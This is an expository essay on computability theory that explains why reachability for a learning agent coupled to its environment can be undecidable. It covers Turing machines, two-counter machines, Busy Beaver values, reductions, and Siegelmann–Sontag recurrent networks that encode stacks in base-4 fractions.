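# Why a learning agent coupled to its environment inherits undecidable reachability

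## Machines, learners and the reachability question

A learning agent is a program that acts on its environment, receives observations and rewards, and updates its parameters in response. Anyone verifying such an agent before switching it on soon has to ask whether the agent and its environment, started in a given state, will ever reach some other state, such as one where a valve is open or an account has been emptied. This is called a reachability question.

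For many classes of system, no algorithm answers the reachability question correctly in every case. This result dates from the 1930s and concerns computing machines with unlimited memory. It extends to a learning agent when the agent's numbers, its environment, or the two together can serve as unlimited memory. Stating exactly when that happens requires definitions from computability theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward.

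### Turing machines and halting

Alan Turing described his machines in 1936 to show that no mechanical procedure decides every statement of first-order logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* sets out a modern version, which has a finite set of internal states, an endless tape of squares, and a head that scans one square at a time. For each pair of internal state and scanned symbol, a finite table lists the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next internal state. A *configuration* consists of the contents of the tape, the position of the head, and the internal state. Each configuration determines the next, so the first configuration determines the machine's whole future.

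The *halting problem* is to decide, for any given machine and starting tape, whether the machine ever stops. Turing posed the question differently, for machines that print the digits of a number and, if well-behaved, never stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved that no machine can decide which machines are well-behaved, and then that no machine can decide which ones will ever print a particular symbol, such as 0. The second problem is already a reachability question.

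To prove that halting is undecidable, suppose a program H correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever" for any program and input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and runs H on P with P's own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Suppose we run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have output "halts", but then D loops. If D loops, H must have output "runs forever", but then D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Cantor's proof that the real numbers outnumber the whole numbers.

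A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm gives the correct yes or no on every instance, and *undecidable* if none does. It is *semi-decidable* if some procedure confirms every "yes" instance but may run forever on a "no" instance. Halting is undecidable, but it is semi-decidable, because one can run the machine and report "yes" if it stops. The opposite problem, whether a machine never halts, is not even semi-decidable. If it were, one could decide halting by running the two procedures side by side on any machine and waiting for one of them to finish.

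Most undecidability proofs since Turing's use *reductions* rather than diagonal arguments. A reduction from problem P to problem Q is a computable function f that turns each instance x of P into an instance f(x) of Q, such that x is a "yes" instance of P exactly when f(x) is a "yes" instance of Q. An algorithm for Q would then give an algorithm for P, so if P is undecidable, Q is too. To prove a question about learning agents undecidable, one therefore has to translate instances of the halting problem into instances of that question. Translating learning agents into Turing machines does not establish undecidability.

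### Two counters are enough

Turing machines are awkward to build inside other systems, since a tape has many squares. Authors of reductions therefore often start from something barer. A *two-counter machine* is a finite program with two counters, each holding a whole number of any size from zero upwards. *On Decidable and Undecidable Extensions of Simply Typed Lambda Calculus* (2024) defines it with three kinds of instruction:

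- add one to a counter and go to a named line;
- if a counter is zero, go to one named line, otherwise subtract one from it and go to another;
- halt.

A configuration is just three numbers: the current line and the two counter values.

Minsky (1961), in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag" and other Topics in Theory*, proved that a machine with two counters is as powerful as a Turing machine. Each counter is a tape that is blank except for a mark at one end, so it stores only the head's distance from the mark. To simulate a Turing machine whose tape holds only zeros and ones, Minsky reads the tape as a binary number k and calls the head's position x. He stores both in one counter as the single whole number 2^k · 3^(2^x) and uses the other counter as scratch space. The Turing machine's internal state becomes the current line of the program.

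Suppose the tape holds 101, which is five in binary, and the head stands at position 2. The counter then holds 2^5 · 3^4 = 2,592. Moving the head to position 3 means doubling the exponent of 3. The program first divides by 3 and multiplies by 5 until no factor of 3 is left, then replaces each factor of 5 with a factor of 9 in the same way. The result is 2^5 · 3^8 = 209,952. Each multiplication only requires emptying one counter a unit at a time while filling the other. The method is extremely slow, but speed doesn't affect whether the machine halts. The halting problem for two-counter machines is therefore undecidable.

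Small changes to the machine can make halting decidable. One is to give the program a single counter that it can only raise, lower and test for zero. Such a counter is a restricted form of a pushdown store (a stack of symbols with access only to the top), and *minsky the theorist* (2016), a blog post on Minsky's theoretical work, notes that halting is decidable for machines with one pushdown store. Another is to restrict the jumps. Dudenhefner (2022), in *Constructive Many-one Reduction from the Halting Problem to Semi-unification (Extended Version)*, warns that the subtraction instruction in Minsky's later textbook jumps only when the counter is zero. With two counters and no other jump instruction, halting is decidable. Unbounded memory is therefore not enough for undecidability; the program also needs enough control over what it does next.

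### Reachability, and why waiting does not settle it

Halting is a special case of reachability. A deterministic system in discrete time consists of a set X of possible states and a function f that sends each state to its successor. Bournez and Pouly (2018), in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*, use this description for everything from Turing machines to neural networks. The *reachability problem* is to decide, given f, a starting state x₀ and a target set T, whether the sequence x₀, f(x₀), f(f(x₀)), … ever enters T. For a two-counter machine, the states are its configurations, and halting is reachability with the halting configurations as the target. According to *Computing stationary probability distributions and large deviation rates for constrained random walks*, the problem stays undecidable even when the target is just the starting configuration, with both counters at zero.

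In safety work the target is usually a set of bad states, so the asymmetry of semi-decidable problems matters in practice. If a deterministic system starts from a known state and enters the bad set, its run proves that the set is reachable. If it has not entered the set after a million steps, that does not rule out entering it on the next. *Temporal logic with predicate abstraction* states that the set of two-counter machines that never halt when started from zero is not recursively enumerable (that is, not semi-decidable). A safety engineer hopes to find that the system never enters the bad set, but no general procedure can confirm this in every case where it is true.

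No program can compute, for every n, how long to wait before concluding that an n-state Turing machine started on a blank tape will never halt. The Busy Beaver function S(n) is the largest number of steps that any two-symbol machine with n states takes before halting, if it starts on a blank tape and halts at all. A machine still running after S(n) steps will run forever, so a program that computed S, or any upper bound on it, could decide halting on blank tapes, which is also impossible. The known values are 1, 6, 21 and 107 for one to four states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that the value for five states is 47,176,870. For six states, the current record-holder runs for more steps than a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

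Machines that never halt can be just as misleading to watch. Blanchard and colleagues describe one with five states that settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. To prove that such machines never halt, the collaboration mostly looked for a particular set of configurations instead of relying on a run. The set must include every configuration the machine visits and no halting configuration, and one step from any configuration in the set must lead to a configuration in the set. But no algorithm can find a proof, of this or any other kind, for every machine that runs forever.

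### Learners and their environments

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's environment as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability for every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees an observation, whose probabilities depend on the state, instead of the state itself. It may have to remember past observations to act well. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on what the agent has seen.

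A *learner* is an agent with parameters, a policy that reads them, and an update rule that changes them from experience. This definition refers to the agent's internal workings because behaviour alone does not separate learners from other agents. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as any function from the history of actions and observations to probabilities over the next action. On that definition, a neural network in the middle of training is one fixed policy with a long memory. The paper also proves that any agent can be described, in infinitely many ways, as switching among simpler agents in response to experience. The stored parameters and the update rule are what matter for verification, because they determine which computations the system can carry out.

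The following learner is about the smallest that shows the problem. Its environment is a valve with two states, closed and open, and it has two actions, wait and push. Waiting leaves the valve closed and gives a reward of 1. Pushing opens it. The learner stores one number w, initially 0, and after each reward r it replaces w with (w + r)/2, a running average that favours recent rewards. It waits until w is at least some threshold c, then pushes.

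After t updates w equals 1 − 2^(−t), so the values run 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375. With c = 0.9 the valve opens after four updates. With c = 1 − 2^(−1000) it opens after a thousand, and with c = 1 it never opens. Someone who watches the last two valves for 999 steps sees no difference between them, but algebra shows that the valve with c = 1 stays closed, because whenever w is below 1, so is (w + 1)/2. This argument depends on exact arithmetic. If the computer rounds w to three decimal places, with halves going up, w reaches exactly 1 after ten updates, and the valve with c = 1 opens. The environment alone has two states, but the joint state of valve position and w has infinitely many possible values in exact arithmetic.

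Reachability needs a more careful definition in random systems, because the same start can lead to different runs. Three common versions of the question ask whether the system reaches the target with positive probability, with probability one, or with probability above a given threshold. Suppose each wait earns a reward of 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. With c = 0.9, four 1s in a row are enough to open the valve from any starting value of w, and an endless series of tosses contains such a streak with probability one. An endless run of zeros is still possible, but it has probability zero. If the first push also has a 1/4 chance of jamming the valve permanently, the valve opens with probability 3/4. The target is then reached with positive probability and with probability above a threshold of one half, but not above a threshold of 0.9 or with probability one.

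These versions differ in whether a program can confirm a "yes" answer in finite time. If each step has finitely many possible outcomes with known rational probabilities, a program can add up the probabilities of all histories that reach the target within n steps, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The total converges to the true probability of reaching the target. If that probability is positive, or strictly above the threshold, the total exceeds zero, or the threshold, at some finite n and the program can stop. The program can't always confirm probability one this way, because the total may approach 1 without ever reaching it. All of this assumes a fixed policy. For an MDP or POMDP without one, researchers usually ask whether *some* policy reaches the target with high enough probability. That question is closer to the ones they ask about probabilistic automata (finite machines with random transitions)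 than to whether one particular learner reaches the target.

### A class of systems and a single system

"Undecidable" describes an infinite collection of questions, not a single yes-or-no question about one system with one start and one target. A single question is always answered correctly by either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no", even if nobody can tell which. So the fact that no algorithm handles every system in a class does not imply that nobody can analyse a particular system in it, though people often take it that way.

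The Busy Beaver proof shows that halting can be settled for many particular machines even though it is undecidable in general. Blanchard and colleagues determined whether each of the 181,385,789 five-state machines they had to consider halts, and the proof-checking software Coq verified their proofs. Algorithms that each worked for a large family of machines settled all but 13, which were proved individually. Undecidability didn't prevent this, because it only rules out a single method that also works for every larger machine.

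Reachability can still be very hard to settle for a single system. Other researchers have built a 25-state machine that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if it finds one, so it runs forever exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is true. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no proof from those axioms can establish that it does. A proof from stronger axioms may still be possible.

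Even for a single machine, reachability can be undecidable if the target varies. *Most Properties are Undecidable for Transitive Tense Logics* (2026) relies on a theorem that there is a two-counter machine with a fixed starting configuration for which no algorithm can decide which configurations it reaches. Bournez and Pouly make the same observation about dynamical systems that simulate a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine. An engineer may well be able to find out whether one fixed learner reaches one forbidden state, but a tool that decides this for every forbidden state may be impossible to build, even for that same learner.

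Reachability is always decidable in a system with finitely many states, so the remaining question is how much time and memory it takes to decide. The relevant complexity class is often *PSPACE*, which contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE need exponential time, but nobody has proved it.

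## The learner and its environment as one machine

In the valve example, the valve's position and the number w determined the future. A larger learner needs a longer description, but once the description is complete, the agent and its environment form a single machine, and we can ask the reachability question about it as we would about any other machine.

### The joint state and its update map

Write s for the environment's state, θ for the learner's parameters, and m for everything else the learner stores. One turn of the closed loop has four steps:

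1. The environment produces an observation o = obs(s).
2. The policy picks an action a = π(θ, m, o).
3. The environment moves to s′ = env(s, a) and returns a reward r = rew(s, a).
4. The update rule computes new parameters and memory, (θ′, m′) = upd(θ, m, o, a, r).

Together, the four steps make one function F, which maps the joint state (s, θ, m) to its successor (s′, θ′, m′). An update rule that also needs the next observation can store o, a and r in m and run one turn later. If an engineer freezes θ and m, F becomes a function of s alone. Verifying a trained network that no longer learns means analyzing this smaller function.

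F is a function only if m is complete. Many training programs use momentum, which means they keep a running total v of past gradients and subtract a multiple of it from the parameters. Take two learners with the same parameter θ = 1, the same gradient g = 1 and the same rule, v′ = 0.9v + g and θ′ = θ − 0.1v′. If v is 0 in the first learner and 10 in the second, the first learner's parameter moves to 0.9 and the second's moves to 0. If the state included only s and θ, the same state would therefore have two different successors.

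So m has to include optimizer values like v, any past experience the learner still trains on, the clock that controls a learning rate, recent observations if the policy uses them, and the current state of the random number generator. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), the agent's actions may depend on its history only through the agent's state. By that test, a stored item belongs in θ or m if changing it could change a later action or update.

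Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, count even the update rule as part of the agent's state, which matters for a learner that can rewrite its own learning procedure. They also note that a single state-update function can include a function that changes the policy over time. Their definition covers game-playing systems such as DQN and MuZero, but it allows an agent only finitely many states because real computers have finite capacity.

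Theoretical learners often have infinitely many possible states. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) analyses an agent that stores a table of action values, a count of how often it has tried each action in each situation, and the current time. The counts and the clock have no upper limit, but that alone doesn't make the agent a computer, because they only go up. The difference between two counts can fall as well as rise, though, so a policy that compared them would have something close to a counter.

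Either the learner or the environment can introduce randomness. If the learner uses a pseudo-random generator, as software normally does, the generator's state is part of m and the learner's half of F stays deterministic. Dong and colleagues instead feed fresh randomness into each update. In that case, or if the environment is random, a joint state has several possible successors, and we have to choose a probabilistic version of reachability. The arguments below use deterministic loops. If no algorithm can decide reachability for those, none can decide it for a wider class that contains them.

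### What the target can be

A target is any set of joint states, and people who ask whether a learner will "ever do" something may have quite different sets in mind. For the valve with threshold c = 0.9, three candidates are:

- an environment state: the valve is open, whatever θ and m are;
- a region of parameters: w is at least 0.9;
- a behaviour: the policy pushes when the valve is closed, which holds in every joint state where π(θ, m, "closed") = push.

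The second and third targets coincide here, and the learner reaches them one turn before the valve opens. In larger systems, the loop can reach one target without reaching another. Training may give a network parameters with which it would push in some state that never occurs again, so the loop reaches the behaviour target but never the environment target. Or a random exploratory action may open the valve while the policy's preferred action is still to wait.

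The candidates also differ in how easily a program can test them. Checking for an environment state or a simple region of parameters takes a comparison or two. Checking what the policy does in a given state takes one run of the policy. Checking whether the policy pushes in at least one state is harder when there are infinitely many states, and there may be no general test. Checking whether the policy has settled for good is harder still, because the answer depends on every later turn of the loop.

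### The reduction and its premises

Suppose someone wants to prove that reachability is undecidable for some class of closed loops. The usual method is to translate each two-counter machine M, with its input, into a loop in the class. The translation has to satisfy three premises:

1. A program can compute, from M and any configuration c of M, a description of the loop and a joint state J(c) that encodes c.
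2. There is a fixed number k such that k turns of the loop take J(c) to J(c′), where c′ is the machine's next configuration.
3. There is a target set T, which a program can test, such that the loop enters T exactly when the encoded machine halts.

The loop starts at J(c₀), where c₀ is the machine's starting configuration. Applying premise 2 repeatedly shows that the joint state after kn turns is J(cₙ). By premise 3, the loop enters T if and only if M halts. A program R that decided reachability for every loop in the class would therefore also decide halting, so R does not exist.

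*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) also states, for dynamical systems in general, that if a system simulates a Turing machine, the machine's halting problem reduces to the system's reachability problem. If the machine is universal, reachability is undecidable even for a single loop in which only the starting state varies.

Without premise 1, the starting state could already contain the answer to whether M halts. For example, w could be 1 if M halts and 0 if it doesn't, in a loop whose state never changes and whose target is w = 1. The loop is then in its target exactly when M halts, but nobody can compute the starting state, so nothing follows about R. Andrade and colleagues therefore require a starting point that a program can compute in finite time.

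Premise 2 can fail because small errors build up. Andrade and colleagues prove that the replicator dynamic, a continuous-time learning rule from game theory, can simulate a universal Turing machine. For the discrete-time version, the multiplicative weights algorithm, their bound on the deviation from the continuous rule grows exponentially with the number of steps. A small enough step size keeps the deviation harmless if the length of the run is known beforehand. The algorithm can therefore simulate machines for which a known number of steps settles whether they halt, but halting is decidable for those machines. They left open whether the algorithm can simulate Turing machines in general.

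The number of turns per machine step doesn't have to be a fixed k. A translation still works if that number is finite but grows, as in Minsky's simulation of a Turing machine by two counters. It fails if the loop can stall forever within one machine step, because a machine that halts could then correspond to a loop that never enters T.

If no algorithm can test whether a state belongs to the target set T, reachability can be undecidable because of T rather than the loop between learner and environment. For example, suppose all computer programs are numbered, the joint state is a whole number that never changes, and T is the set of numbers whose programs halt. The system reaches T only if its starting number is already in T. No algorithm can decide that for every starting number, so reachability is undecidable, but only because of how T was chosen, and the result has no bearing on learners.

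Even if a target can be tested, it may be the wrong one for the question being asked. Andrade and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can decide in general whether learning in games converges to an equilibrium, because convergence is a special case of reachability. This does not follow, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. The targets in their construction correspond to the tape contents when the machine halts. A proof about equilibria would have to connect halting with closeness to an equilibrium.

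### When the environment already carries the machine

The premises don't specify which part of the joint state encodes the configuration. In their undecidability proofs, Abel and colleagues encode the whole configuration in s. Their paper on continual reinforcement learning treats every agent as switching among simpler ones.

A *basis* is a set of simpler agents. It *generates* an agent in a given environment if, after every history that can occur there, some member of the basis would act as the agent does. An agent *sometimes reaches* a basis if, after at least one possible history, it acts exactly like one particular member from then on. For a neural network, the basis could contain one agent for each setting of the weights, with learning switched off. Reaching the basis then means that the network behaves as if it has stopped learning. Because this requires agreement at every later step,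 it isn't reachability of a testable target, despite the name.

Both proofs begin with an arbitrary Turing machine and input. The environment outputs the machine's configurations as observations, one per step. In the proof about "reaches", the agent reports "not yet" until a halting configuration appears, and "halted" from then on. The basis contains a single agent, which always reports "halted". The first agent eventually agrees with it permanently if and only if the machine halts, so a program that decided "reaches" would also decide the halting problem.

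In the proof about "generates", the agent takes a do-nothing action at every step except directly after a halting configuration, when it takes a "halt" action. The basis contains only one agent, which always does nothing. Since there is no other agent to switch to, the basis generates the first agent exactly when the machine never halts. "Generates" is therefore not even semi-decidable, because a procedure that confirmed all its "yes" instances would also confirm every machine that runs forever, which no procedure can do.

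Neither agent learns in any ordinary sense. Each follows a fixed rule and needs at most one bit of memory, to record whether a halting configuration has appeared. In the proof about "reaches", the agent's actions don't affect the environment, so one could replace the agent with a lamp wired to the machine's halting state and ask whether the lamp ever comes on. The observations in the proofs are whole configurations, of which there are infinitely many, but the proofs would also work if the environment output only "running" or "halted".

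The proofs establish that no general method exists for analysing even trivial agents in unrestricted environments. Abel and colleagues expect most questions about arbitrary agents in unconstrained environments to be undecidable, but suggest that some special cases may be decidable, perhaps efficiently. The undecidability does not depend on the agent learning, so freezing its parameters would not remove it. Replacing the environment with a finite one would make both questions decidable, provided the agent's memory is also finite.

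### When the parameters carry it

At the other extreme, the environment has a single state and θ encodes the whole configuration. In exact arithmetic, one rational number can encode a complete tape, and some update rules can change its digits to carry out a machine step. The replicator result is close to this case, except that it uses continuous time. Its environment is a fixed table of payoffs, and the learner's action probabilities encode the configuration. Freezing the parameters does help in this case, because nothing else in the loop changes.

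A verifier can often tell the two cases apart by replacing one part of the loop with a finite substitute and checking whether reachability is still undecidable. In some loops, though, replacing either part makes reachability decidable.

### When neither part suffices alone

The example that follows is an original illustration, not a published result, though it rests on published theorems about counter machines.

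A cart stands in an endless corridor of cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a wall behind cell 0. A control panel with finitely many settings moves the cart. The environment's state s consists of the panel's setting and the cart's cell p. The learner is crude. It has one parameter, a non-negative integer w, and two buttons. It presses green if w is above zero and red if w is zero. Each reward r is −1, 0 or 1. After receiving it, the learner replaces w with w + r, or with 0 if the sum is negative. The learner stores nothing else and needs no observations.

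Let each panel setting be a line of a two-counter program, with p as the first counter and w as the second. The panel has no direct access to w, only to the button the learner has just pressed. Each kind of line works as follows.

| Line of the program | What the environment does | Effect on w |
|---|---|---|
| Add one to the first counter, go to line j | Moves the cart one cell away from the wall, gives reward 0, sets the panel to j | None |
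| If the first counter is zero go to i, otherwise subtract one and go to j | With the cart in cell 0, sets the panel to i; otherwise moves the cart one cell towards the wall and sets the panel to j; gives reward 0 | None |
| Add one to the second counter, go to line j | Gives reward 1, sets the panel to j | Up by one |
| If the second counter is zero go to i, otherwise subtract one and go to j | After red, gives reward 0 and sets the panel to i; after green, gives reward −1 and sets the panel to j | Down by one after green |
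| Halt | Leaves everything as it is, gives reward 0 | None |

Here is a small program to check this on:

1. If the first counter is zero go to 3, otherwise subtract one and go to 2.
2. If the second counter is zero go to 5, otherwise subtract one and go to 1.
3. If the second counter is zero go to 4, otherwise subtract one and go to 5.
4. Halt.
5. Add one to the first counter and go to 5.

The program lowers the counters in turn and halts if and only if they start out equal. The joint state is written (line, p, w), and this run starts at (1, 1, 1). The cart moves to cell 0 and the panel to line 2, which gives (2, 0, 1). The learner presses green, so the reward is −1 and the joint state becomes (1, 0, 0). The cart is now at the wall, so the panel goes to line 3. On the fourth turn, the learner presses red, and the panel goes to line 4 and halts.

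If the loop starts instead at (1, 1, 2), with a weight larger by one, it passes through (2, 0, 2), (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 1). The learner then presses green where it pressed red before. The panel goes to line 5, and the cart rolls away from the wall forever.

All three premises hold. The triple (line, p, w) is already the machine's configuration, one turn of the loop carries out one machine step, and the target is the set of joint states in which the panel shows a halt line. Since halting is undecidable for two-counter machines, no algorithm can decide, for every panel, starting cell and starting weight, whether the panel ever shows a halt line, even though the learner is the same in all of these loops.

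Suppose the corridor has a finite learner, for instance one whose weight cannot rise above 1,000. The panel's setting and the weight then have only finitely many combinations, say n, and the cart's cell is the only unbounded number left. The loop is therefore a one-counter machine, for which halting is decidable.

While the cart stays out of cell 0, each combination determines the next, so some combination repeats within n turns. If the cart is then at least as far from the wall as before, the same stretch repeats forever and no new combination can appear. If the cart is closer, further repetitions bring it to the wall. There are only n joint states with the cart in cell 0, so a run that keeps returning there must eventually repeat one of them exactly. A program can therefore follow the run until it reaches a halt line or a repetition that rules one out.

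The same argument works with the roles exchanged. If w remains unbounded and the learner is given any finite deterministic environment, w is the only counter, and the policy depends only on whether w is zero.

If the environment is random, the probability of reaching the target is positive exactly when some possible run reaches it. Researchers have studied this as reachability in nondeterministic machines, which may have several permitted next steps. In *Symmetric two-counter machines*, Jaros, Kamiński and colleagues (2026) report that one-counter reachability is NP-complete when the amounts added and subtracted are written in binary. NP-complete problems are decidable, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them. When the amounts are written in unary, as tally marks, the problem is NL-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time. This easier case includes steps of one cell.

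A verifier could therefore have a fast, correct program that decides reachability for the corridor with any finite learner, and another for the learner with any finite environment, but still have no program that decides it for the corridor and the learner together.

A close published parallel is *History-Constrained Systems* (2026), which attaches two guards to a finite automaton. Each guard has a single state and tracks one counter. Together they simulate a two-counter machine, so no algorithm can decide whether such a system accepts at least one sequence of actions. The proof depends on testing the counters for zero as often as needed. Reachability in a two-counter machine becomes decidable if the number of zero tests is bounded by a function of the machine's size alone.

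Reachability is undecidable only if both counters can be tested for zero. Leroux and Sutre (2020), in *Reachability in Two-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems with States*, prove that reachability is decidable and PSPACE-complete for machines with two counters when only one can be tested for zero. In the corridor, the learner's choice of button tests w. If that choice stopped depending on w, the panel and the cart would run as a one-counter machine, with w as a tally that affects nothing.

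The loop must also be able to change the two numbers separately. Jaros and colleagues consider nondeterministic two-counter machines with a symmetry condition: wherever the machine may add a to the first counter and b to the second, it may also add b to the first and a to the second. If a panel of this kind could move the cart forward, it could also reward the learner instead. They prove that reachability is decidable for these machines, even with unrestricted zero tests. It stays undecidable if only the zero tests are symmetric and the additions are not. They conjecture that reachability is also decidable for fully symmetric machines with three or more counters, but nobody has proved this.

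## How one exact number can hold a whole tape

In the corridor, the cart's cell and the learner's weight stored information only in their size, so the loop needed room for arbitrarily large numbers. A number between 0 and 1 can store information in its digits instead, and exact arithmetic puts no limit on how many digits it can have. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, used this to simulate any given Turing machine with a neural network of fixed size.

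The network is *recurrent*, which means that its outputs at one step are its inputs at the next. It has N units, and each unit i holds one number xᵢ, its *activation*. At every step all the units update together:

xᵢ′ = σ(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢNxN + cᵢ)

The weights a and biases c are rational constants. The *saturated linear function* σ(z) is 0 for negative z, equals z between 0 and 1, and is 1 for larger z. Since N is fixed and every activation stays between 0 and 1, an unlimited tape can fit only in the activations' digits.

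### A stack written as a fraction

It is easier to start with a stack than with a tape. A program can add a symbol to the top of a stack (push), remove the top symbol (pop) or read it. For a stack of bits a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, counted from the top, Siegelmann and Sontag use the number

q = (2a₁ + 1)/4 + (2a₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2aₖ + 1)/4ᵏ.

In base 4, each 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1 and each 1 becomes the digit 3. The number 0 represents the empty stack. Every stack operation is then a short formula:

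| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) |
| Test for emptiness (0 if empty, 1 if not) | σ(4q) |
| Push the symbol a | q/4 + (2a + 1)/4 |
| Pop | 4q − 2·(top symbol) − 1 |

For example, the stack 1, 0, 1 has the code 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To read its top, a unit computes 4 · 55/64 − 2 = 23/16, which σ cuts down to 1. Popping gives 4 · 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code of 0, 1. The top of that stack is σ(−1/4) = 0. Pushing the 1 back gives 7/64 + 3/4 = 55/64, the original code.

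The unused digits leave gaps between the codes, which allow a continuous function to read the stack. If the top symbol is 0, q is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, whatever lies underneath. If the top symbol is 1, q is at least 3/4. Since no stack has a code between 1/2 and 3/4, σ(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1 over that interval and is still exactly 0 or 1 for every stack. The emptiness test uses the gap between 0 and 1/4 in the same way.

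Ordinary binary has no such gaps. The bits 0111…1, with n ones, would have the code 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and a single 1 would have the code 1/2. A function that is 0 at the first number and 1 at the second needs an average slope of 2ⁿ⁺¹ between them, and no fixed set of weights provides that slope for every n. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 could separate them, but Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, considers it unreasonable to assume that a physical device can separate values that are arbitrarily close together. Binary would also give the empty stack and a stack of zeros the same code.

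A base-4 digit takes two bits, so each stored symbol adds two bits to the precision q requires. In binary, 55/64 is 0.110111, with 11 for each 1 on the stack and 01 for the 0. The last bit is always 1, so a stack of a million symbols needs exactly two million binary places. Popping multiplies any error in q by four, so a rounding error too small to affect the top symbol now will corrupt a lower symbol by the time that symbol reaches the top.

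### Two stacks make a tape

A Turing machine's head moves both ways, so the network needs two stacks. The right stack contains the scanned symbol and everything to its right. The left stack contains everything to the left of the head, with the nearest symbol on top. If a stack is empty, the rest of the tape on that side is blank.

Suppose the right stack is 1, 0, 1 and the left stack is a single 0, and the machine's rule is to replace the scanned 1 with a 0 and move right. The network pops the right stack, changing its code from 55/64 to 7/16, and pushes the new 0 onto the left stack, changing its code from 1/4 to 5/16. The head now scans the 0 on top of the right stack. To move left instead, the network would replace the top symbol of the right stack, then pop the top symbol of the left stack and push it onto the right.

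The network also has to apply the right operation at the right time. Multiplying each operation's result by 1 or 0 would do this, but a unit can only add its inputs with fixed weights. Jordan Pollack, who had described a universal network that multiplied activations, conjectured in 1987 that multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag refuted this by using the cut-off in σ as a switch. If b is 0 or 1 and q lies between 0 and 1, then σ(q + b − 1) is q when b = 1 and 0 when b = 0. Each stack has four of these units, one each for "no change", "push 0", "push 1" and "pop". At most one is above zero at a time, so their sum is the stack's new code.

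The machine's finite table determines the switches b. Separate units indicate the current internal state, and σ(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₘ − m + 1) is 1 exactly when all m input bits are 1, so a unit can detect any combination of internal state and stack readings. One further unit stays at 0 until the machine halts and then changes to 1. A program can compute the weights and starting activations, and a fixed number of updates carries out each machine step, so the halting problem reduces to whether the network reaches a state in which the halting unit is 1. Therefore, no algorithm can decide reachability for all networks of this kind.

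If the machine is universal, one network with fixed weights is enough, and only the starting activations vary. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing computability with neural nets*, built a universal network with fewer than 100,000 units, but it stored the tape in unary and ran exponentially slower than the machine. The 1992 network has 1,058 units and needs four updates per machine step. Siegelmann later reduced the number of units to 886, of which 16 handle input and output, and called even this estimate very conservative. The journal version is Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*.

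*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) presents a program that takes the table of a Turing machine or stack machine and computes the weights of a network that simulates it, without any training. The network can be either a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, or a Siegelmann–Sontag network. One version of the Siegelmann–Sontag network completes each machine step in a single update, but this requires wider gaps and therefore base 40 instead of base 4. Bates calculates that, because of rounding errors, this version can perform only nine pops reliably in standard 64-bit arithmetic, enough to check whether eight parentheses are balanced.

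### Integer, rational and real weights

The network's activations hold the tape, and its weights stay fixed. In the closed loop, the activations are part of the memory m and the weights are the parameters θ. The weights are also simple numbers. Siegelmann notes that one version needs only fractions with denominators from 1 to 4 and numerators from −4 to 8. Whether weights can carry a computation when learning changes them is a separate question.

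The kind of number allowed as a weight still matters a great deal. Siegelmann matches three kinds of weights to three classes of problems. Each problem is a set of bit strings, and the network has to decide whether its input belongs to the set.

| Weights | What the networks can decide | In polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | What finite automata can decide | The same |
| Rational | What Turing machines can decide | P |
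| Real | Every set of bit strings | P/poly |

With integer weights and biases, activations that start at 0 are always 0 or 1, because σ maps every integer to one of those two values. A network of N units then has at most 2ᴺ states. If the activations instead start as multiples of 1/D, they remain multiples of 1/D. Each unit then has at most D + 1 possible values, so the network still has finitely many states. The formula for pushing a symbol divides by four, so it needs a weight that is not an integer.

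With real weights, the networks can compute more than Turing machines can, but only because the weights can already contain the answers. If all Turing machines are numbered, one such weight is the number w between 0 and 1 whose i-th base-4 digit is 3 if machine i halts on a blank tape and 1 if it does not. A network with w among its constants can copy it into an activation, pop it i − 1 times and read the next digit to determine whether machine i halts. No algorithm can compute the digits of w, so nobody can write the network down, and a reduction can't use it.

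Reading such a table takes time because there are 2ⁿ bit strings of length n, so an answer may lie exponentially deep in w. Accordingly, Siegelmann and Sontag write in the abstract of *Analog computation via neural networks* (1994) that networks with real weights have unbounded power in exponential time and limited power in polynomial time, though still more than Turing machines have. The class P/poly contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each input length has its own circuit, even if no program can generate all the circuits.

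No finite experiment could reveal this extra power because, as Siegelmann points out, rational constants could replace the real ones over any finite stretch of time without changing the qualitative behaviour. What follows therefore uses only integer and rational weights.

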